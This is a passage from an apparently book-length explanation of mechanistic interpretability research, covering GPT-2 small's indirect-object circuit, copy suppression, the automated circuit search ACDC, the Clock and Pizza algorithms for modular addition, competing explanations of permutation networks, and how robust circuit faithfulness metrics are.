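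They might pass on the name ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the place where the repeated name first stood"). To separate these, the team built prompts in which each signal could be wrong independently of the other. Substituting random names in the same places leaves only the position correct, for example, while exchanging the first two names leaves only the name correct. The team then patched the four heads' outputs from each set of prompts into the original runs and measured the logit difference:

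| Name signal | Correct position | Reversed position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With a correct name and a reversed position, the score is negative, so the model now prefers "John". The six results roughly fit the formula

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,N,$$

where P is 1 for a correct position and −1 for a reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or reversed name. Both signals matter, but position matters more than twice as much. Adding words at the start of the prompt had almost no effect, which suggests that the heads encode the distance between the two Johns instead of an absolute position. The team could not say more precisely what either signal consists of.

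The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" without reading from it, so they must get it from other heads. Path patching into the values, which are what a head copies, found four such heads. At the second "John", two of them, called duplicate token heads, read from the first "John". The other two read from "went", the word after the first "John", and looked like induction heads. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, so the team searched for those with another round of path patching and found two. The team then ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, which have no grammar or meaning for the model to use, and all six heads showed the expected attention patterns.

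The team then tested whether the induction heads supply the position. Patching in outputs with an altered position lowered the score by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. Elsewhere, induction heads help to predict the next token, but in this circuit they supply a position, by a mechanism that the team did not investigate.

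The evidence is weaker for these early heads than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues list several checks of the weights that they did not have time to do. Three of the early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurred attention patterns, so the team called them "fuzzy" versions of their classes. The team also left the feed-forward layers unexplained. Removing any single feed-forward layer after the first has little effect, but removing all the layers after the first lowers the score to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name.

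### Backup heads

To check that it had found all the heads that copy names, the team removed the three name movers together. The score fell by only 5%, much less than expected if those heads did most of the copying. The team then repeated the path patching experiment on the model without them and found other heads that now wrote the right name, though their direct effects had been small in the intact model.

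The team chose eight of them and called them backup name movers. The cut-off was a 2% effect on the score, which the team admitted was an arbitrary choice. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend more to John.

Backup heads undermine the field's most basic experiment, because removing an important part may barely change the behaviour. They also add work, because an analyst has to look for them in a network that already has parts missing, and removing a different set of parts may reveal different backup heads.

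### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The team then tested the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average when every head outside the circuit is ablated.

The team measured faithfulness as the gap between the two scores, |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score.

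This test can't detect missing backups. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each do the whole task. An analyst who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness addresses this by removing the same heads K from both the circuit and the model and requiring the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to stay small whatever K is. In the example, removing the known circuit leaves the analyst with nothing, while the model still works.

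A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole classes produced only small gaps. But a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit clearly fails this test. The failure is also hard to learn from because the sets that caused it mix heads from several classes. One combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

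To check that every head is needed (minimality), the team looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scored 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised this to 1.01. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original value, though some backup heads only just reached that. A change in either direction counted, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it, after the other two name movers, raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

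Faithfulness alone establishes little about a circuit, as a comparison with a simpler one shows. The team left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the fuzzy ones, leaving 13 heads. This smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

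The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out names that occur twice, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but not the detailed roles of the 26 heads. As the team says, someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

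### A whole paper on one head

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later studied one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, in *Copy Suppression*, using ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John. They found that the head has little to do with names in particular. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head reads from that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

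Over text in general, the head reduces the model's errors by suppressing repeated words. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the head suppresses it, though not enough to change the answer. Someone who saw only those prompts would conclude that the head's role is to suppress correct names.

To establish this, McDougall and colleagues separately tested what the head writes and where it reads. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head reads a token, that same token is among the ten it pushes down most. They then used the QK matrix, which scores where a head reads from, to pair every possible prediction with every possible earlier token. For 95.7% of predictions, the matching token scored highest. GPT-2 small represents tokens the same way at its input and output, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. A control with input vectors on both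 sides gave much weaker matches.

The last test measured how much of the head the explanation covers. The team let the head read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens. Averages replaced everything else. Then the team compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}.$$

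Each D is an average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is measured with the reduced head, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by an average. The result was 76.9%, which leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained. In 2023 the team believed its account of the head was the most comprehensive of any component in a language model, but the account does not predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word.

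Copy suppression explains part of the backup effect. When an analyst removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation in the indirect-object task. The backup name movers instead read less from a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that controls this change.

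A newer explanation is that the backup heads oppose the upstream signal all the time, and ablation removes that opposition rather than switching the heads on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single ablation can't distinguish a head that switches on when the signal is lost from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They varied the strength of the signal in steps instead. The response of a head that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a proportional response should follow a straight line. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven counteracted the signal. The other three did not fit, so the explanation is not yet complete even for this circuit.

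### Errors, and other models

In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the 26-head circuit on the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, 884 out of 100,000. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of those, the circuit gave the correct name, so it can't explain most of the model's mistakes.

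A search recovered some of the missing computations by adding 63 nodes, each an attention head at one position in the sentence. On new prompts, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at most.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands. Replacing it with the information they would carry for "snack" corrected 107 of the errors. When the team held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object affects which name the model rules out, and the three-step procedure doesn't account for that. The procedure may still be a fair summary of the usual case, since the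 model is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Two networks that do the same task may also use different circuits. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries a model's answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt with a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer.

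He and colleagues applied this test to ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. Two of these networks did the task with 99% and 97% accuracy, but one carried the answer in a single head and the other in five. An analyst who has decoded one network may therefore have to start again on another that differs only in its seed. Rai and colleagues make the more general point that if circuits don't carry over between models and tasks, each combination needs a separate effort.

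### Automating the search for connections

Much of the work on the indirect-object circuit was repeated patching, which a program can do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm for it called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes. Edges connect one node's output to a later node's input. Because every node adds to the same residual stream, nodes can connect across many layers, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

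The researcher supplies prompts, contrast prompts and a threshold. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the contrast prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence.
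4. If the increase is below the threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

For example, the threshold in one run was 0.0575. When the graph's divergence is 0.20, an edge is removed if cutting it would raise the divergence to 0.23, but kept if the divergence would rise to 0.30.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One of these lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. The researchers' reconstruction of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC returned about a quarter of them. ACDC didn't necessarily miss the rest, because the reconstruction connects whole groups of heads to each other and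 probably includes edges that don't matter.

On the indirect-object task, a run with 50 sentences from one template took eight minutes on a single graphics processor. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 known ones, and these were enough to do the task. It missed the other 17, including both negative heads. Removing a negative head improves the score, so a search for heads that help will discard it. With the logit difference as the measure, the researchers couldn't recover the negative heads at all. With KL divergence, they found them only at a much lower threshold, which kept 443 edges and brought in several heads that the original study had not documented. The algorithm doesn't determine which threshold is right. In at least one other task, the result also depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

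The speed-up applies only to finding the parts. A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the parts beforehand, and explain the parts afterwards. ACDC can show that a head matters to the choice between Mary and John, but Wang and colleagues needed specially designed prompts to learn that the S-inhibition heads pass on mainly a position rather than a name.

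## An algorithm read from weights, then revised: modular addition and group operations

Researchers have come much closer to a complete decoding with networks that do arithmetic on a small set of numbers. These networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can check every one in seconds, so researchers don't have to rely on a sample of prompts that might be unrepresentative. The mathematics of the tasks has also long been well understood. Even so, researchers have had to revise the recovered algorithms more than once.

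The standard task is modular addition: add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, four hours after 10 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training pairs, and became almost perfect on the unseen pairs only after around 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

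### Adding by rotation

The algorithm that the team recovered treats numbers as points on a circle. For a frequency k, write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The number a then sits at the angle $w_k a$, so its coordinates are $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and passing p means going once more round the circle. The network proceeds in four steps:

1. Its embedding, a table of weights with one entry per number, turns a and b into these cosines and sines for a few frequencies.
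2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the coordinates of a + b. With α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b, they use the identities
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta.$$
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$
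4. The network adds these values up over its frequencies, and the c with the highest total is its answer.

The score of c is therefore

$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right remainder. So every frequency adds 1 to the right answer's score and less than 1 to all the others.

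Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. For k = 1, the number 3 has the coordinates −0.90 and 0.43, and the number 5 has −0.22 and −0.97. The identities in step 2 turn these into 0.62 and 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1. Steps 3 and 4, with the frequencies 1 and 2, give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
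| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The first frequency gives 1 the highest score, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score fairly close to it. The second frequency lowers the neighbours' scores and raises those of 4 and 5. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency of 1 would give each neighbour of the right answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a small error could change the result. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

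### The evidence for the rule

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue when they applied a Fourier transform to the embedding. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had sizeable waves. Five of these appeared to matter in the later parts of the network. The attention shares and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed.

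The weights from the neurons to the outputs gave more specific evidence. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. If the explanation is right, weighting the neurons' activations by each pattern and adding them up should give $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. These functions accounted for 93–98% of the variance in these sums across inputs. The full rule, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

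The team could also describe 433 of the 512 individual neurons well using products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss (the penalty that training minimises) by only 3% and changed no answers.

Ablations supported the fits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten patterns in the neurons' output halved the loss, and removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. A network rarely improves when an analyst deletes everything the explanation leaves out, and the improvement here suggests that the deleted part was mostly noise.

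The explanation also helped explain why the network suddenly improved on unseen pairs during training. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. The rotation algorithm formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. Even here, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took significant manual effort.

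The identities in step 2 multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products were present in the neurons' output, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not show how the ReLU layer computes them. Most later revisions concern this step.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two nearly identical one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network above. In the other, every attention share was fixed at the same value, so attention could only add the two inputs. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues called the known algorithm the Clock and argued that the network with fixed attention used a different one, which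 they called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, with k = 1, this midpoint lies in the direction of 4. Doubling its angle gives the direction of 8, which is the same as that of 1. The neurons can double an angle t without multiplying anything, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two ReLU neurons are enough to make an absolute value. The resulting score is

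$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two points move towards opposite sides of the circle. Here are the scores of the right answer for three pairs that all add up to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
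| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms rank the right answer first in all three cases, but the Pizza algorithm's margin is small for 2 and 6. A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got every answer right.

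Much of the evidence for the Clock, including the circles, the small set of frequencies, and the damage from removing them, would have looked the same for a Pizza network. When fitted to the fixed-attention network one circle at a time, the Clock's formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained more than 99%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, an analyst might have attributed the variance that the Clock's formula left unexplained to noise.

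Two further measurements distinguished the networks. The first compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. The effects are the same in the Pizza, which begins by averaging the inputs, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. The second measures how much the right answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b. The score is close to 0 if distance explains nearly all the variation and close to 1 if it explains nearly none. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

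The Clock still seemed to describe the kind of network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, but not all similar networks. Zhong and colleagues then blended the two designs in varying proportions. Networks with a higher proportion of ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and the switch between algorithms was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a higher proportion of attention. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms.

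The two algorithms also didn't account for every network. By a strict test, circular embeddings appeared in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left those networks' algorithms for later study.

Zhong and colleagues described what the ReLU layer computes partly by running through all its inputs. "Modular addition without black-boxes" argues that this explains little because the description is as long as the behaviour it describes, and that the method would be impossible with many more inputs. The paper instead explains the layer as performing numerical integration, in which the neurons' contributions approximate an integral, much as a sum of thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

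### Two explanations of one permutation network

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the same set. Another example is the set of 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five items, where combining two means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. A network trained on this group has to output the combined reordering for each of the 14,400 pairs.

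Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn any such group in the way they learn modular addition. Their algorithm assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, which mathematicians call a representation. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

$$\text{trace}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

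where $c^{-1}$ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice the cosine in the rule above.

Permutations have a simple version of this. A reordering of five items can be written as a 5-by-5 matrix, whose trace is the number of items that stay in place. If c is the right answer, undoing it returns all five items to their places, so the trace is 5, the highest possible. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used a slightly reduced form of these matrices, whose trace is one less. It also used the sign of a permutation, which is 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. If the two terms count equally, the right answer scores 4 + 1 = 5, and an answer with two items exchanged scores 2 − 1 = 1.

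The evidence resembled that for modular addition. These two traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits, and using them in place of the real logits lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings used exactly the 17 independent patterns that the two representations need, out of a possible 120. Removing the 4-by-4 matrix product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, and removing the product of the signs raised it to 0.0009. Removing the parts of the activations that the algorithm doesn't use did not change the loss. Chughtai and colleagues found similar results in seven groups and two network designs. Which representations a network learned, and how many, varied with the random seed.

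In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that each neuron's inputs before the ReLU took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. Cosets are equal-sized classes of permutations. For example, one coset contains all the permutations that move a particular item to a particular place.

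A neuron can test whether a combined reordering belongs to this class. For example, it can test whether item 1 ends up in place 5. The first reordering moves item 1 to some place, and the second moves the item in some place to place 5. Item 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then takes the value of the place the second reordering draws from and subtracts the value of the place where the first puts item 1. The result is zero exactly when item 1 ends up in place 5. The ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of item and place, and together their results identify the combined reordering.

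One team said that the network multiplies matrices, and the other said that it checks membership of classes. Both teams supported their claims with fits and interventions. Stander and colleagues write that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### What both explanations left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, since each neuron belonged to a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. Both had missed how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had shown that a neuron's input is zero for the right class, but many choices of weights would achieve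 that, and most would give a poor network. For example, if a neuron's input is also close to zero for many wrong classes, the neuron hardly distinguishes them from the right one.

According to Wu and colleagues, the missing fact is that the neurons in a circuit share the same values. In the example, all 25 item-and-place neurons would use 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places. Write v for these values, b for the reordering done first, a for the one done second, and c for a candidate answer. The place to which b moves item i is b(i). For c to be right, item i should at that point be in the place $a^{-1}(c(i))$, from which a would move it to c(i). In this case the formula that Wu and colleagues give simplifies to

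$$\text{score}(c) = \text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big(v(a^{-1}(c(i))) - v(b(i))\big).$$

For the right answer, the two places agree for every item, so nothing is subtracted. Any wrong answer puts some items in the wrong place. The differences add up to zero over the five items, so at least one must be positive and the score must fall. With the values above, the best wrong answer loses 2. The network therefore gets the right answer without multiplying two matrices.

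This explanation also solved a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. Networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. A circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, since five vectors are enough to represent the places. The other needs ten vectors and so at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tested how much each explanation could guarantee about a network's accuracy. They wrote a program that builds the idealised network an explanation describes and counts the inputs on which the real network is too close to it to give a different answer. (A later section explains how such proofs work in general.) In the idealised network, the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to check all 14,400. The team trained 100 networks on the permutations of five items,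 with these results:

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Shared-value explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation alone | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and could guarantee nothing for roughly half. Inspection showed that a different 45 networks did not fit the explanation, either because their neurons did not all share the same values or because some of the item-and-place combinations were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

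The failures are informative because all the networks had passed the tests the earlier teams relied on. In every network, each neuron belonged to a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues say that only by trying to prove bounds did they find out that they did not fully understand some of the networks. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have counted against the explanation, but passing them supported it only weakly. A low bound is similarly weak evidence against an explanation, because the program has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation does not cover.

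### Claims of one common algorithm

By 2024, researchers had described at least two algorithms for modular addition and another for permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are versions of one general method. It compares the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you work out a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of numbers, and only one number in that range is in both classes.

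A prime modulus can't be split up in this way, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer approximately. In the example with p = 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and the second to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. They prove that if the frequencies are random, the number needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Transformers and other networks with trained embeddings learned roughly that many frequencies. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

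The evidence covers many more networks than the earlier studies did, including networks with up to four layers. But the common algorithm is less specific than the Clock or the Pizza, because it specifies that neurons at several frequencies each narrow down the answer but not how they do so. Two networks can therefore share it and still differ in whether they use the Clock or the Pizza, which is the difference Zhong and colleagues were studying.

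McCracken and colleagues also revised the description of the neurons themselves. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of sines and cosines to the neurons' activations after the ReLU. McCracken and colleagues fitted the sums that go into the ReLU and found that, in the first layer, nearly all of them have the simpler form

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \phi'),$$

where φ and φ′ are constants. This contains no product of a and b. The earlier fit could not have revealed this, because passing such a sum through a ReLU creates products anyway.

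If the form is right, it is evidence against the Clock even in networks with ordinary attention, where attention was supposed to do the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested this on the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They plotted the sums going into all the neurons of one frequency, for every pair of inputs. The points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than lying on a circle, as the Clock predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. The strength of the activations also depended on the distance between a and b, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza.

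The team then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The designs with fixed and ordinary attention were only 0.03 apart on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

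Calling them the same algorithm may still be too strong. The small difference between the two designs is statistically significant, and it is much larger, 0.78, on the first measurement Zhong and colleagues used, which compares the effects of changing each input. The other pairs of designs differ by 0.97 to 1.35 on that measurement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some first-layer neurons in ordinary-attention networks contain a product term, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. The evidence fits a network that works mostly like a Pizza with a little of the Clock mixed in. Measurements of the whole network's behaviour had made that mixture look like a separate algorithm.

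There is less agreement about the common algorithm for groups in general. McCracken and colleagues follow Stander and colleagues in rejecting the matrix explanation for permutations, and they conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets. They did not test groups between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) instead credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset explanations. Starting from a theory of how training proceeds, it derives weights with a property it calls essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main finding. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how networks learn representations of arbitrary finite groups. The representations that Chughtai and colleagues found have therefore held up better than their claim about matrix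 multiplication.

Theory has also begun to explain why networks trained on the same task end up with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that each neuron in a two-layer network starts training with all the frequencies, and that the one that comes to dominate depends on the neuron's random initial weights. McCracken and colleagues still could not explain why networks with trained embeddings end up using only a few frequencies, while networks with one hidden layer and no such embeddings use all of them.

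The most recent revision concerns multiplication modulo a prime. Networks learn this task too, but earlier studies had found that it seemed to need nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the analysts' use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is replaced with an exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$. Multiplying 3 by 5 then means adding the exponents 1 and 5. The sum, 6, counts as 0 because the powers repeat every six steps, so the product is $3^0$, or 1, which is the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. The study trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it with a transform based on these exponents. Only a few frequencies then stood out in the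 embedding, and the neurons fell into clear groups, one for each frequency.

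## Testing a recovered algorithm when the right answer is unknown

Researchers could check every input to networks that do modular arithmetic, but they still had to revise explanations that had passed their tests. Analysts of language models can't try every input, and nobody wrote down the algorithm they are trying to recover. They can work out something that should be true of the network if their explanation is right, then check whether it is. These tests range from checking only outputs, the weakest, to requiring a mathematical proof, the strictest.

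### Predicting what the network will do

An analyst can test a recovered algorithm by using it to predict the network's answers to new inputs. Correct predictions on ordinary inputs are only weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers. For example, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that both add correctly.

Predicting a model's mistakes is more informative. Gao and colleagues expected their model to close a very long nested list with one bracket too few, and it did. A sound procedure for matching brackets would not make that error. But a predicted mistake usually supports only one step of an explanation, as when an extra sentence about Mary misled GPT-2 small.

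### Removing everything outside the circuit

The three criteria of the indirect-object study (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) test the network's internals by ablating everything outside the circuit. A good faithfulness score shows only that the circuit can do the task on average when the rest of the network is ablated in one particular way.

The score depends heavily on how the analyst ablates. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to cut a component's whole output or only some of its connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

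They then retested the 26-head circuit for indirect objects, which had originally achieved 87% of the model's score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
| --- | --- |
| Cut connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from one contrast prompt, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, not only at those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
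| Use more contrast prompts for the average | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens. In that form, its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

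The last row of the table changes how the score is averaged, not the network. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. The circuit's total is 4 out of 5, or 80%, but its scores on the two prompts are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. When the model has almost no preference on a prompt, the percentage can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The errors that Zhang and colleagues later studied point to the same weakness.

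Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, an analyst who describes a circuit as a set of connections should test the connections. Other choices determine what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so to pass the test, a circuit must include the parts of the model that supply it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between Mary and John.

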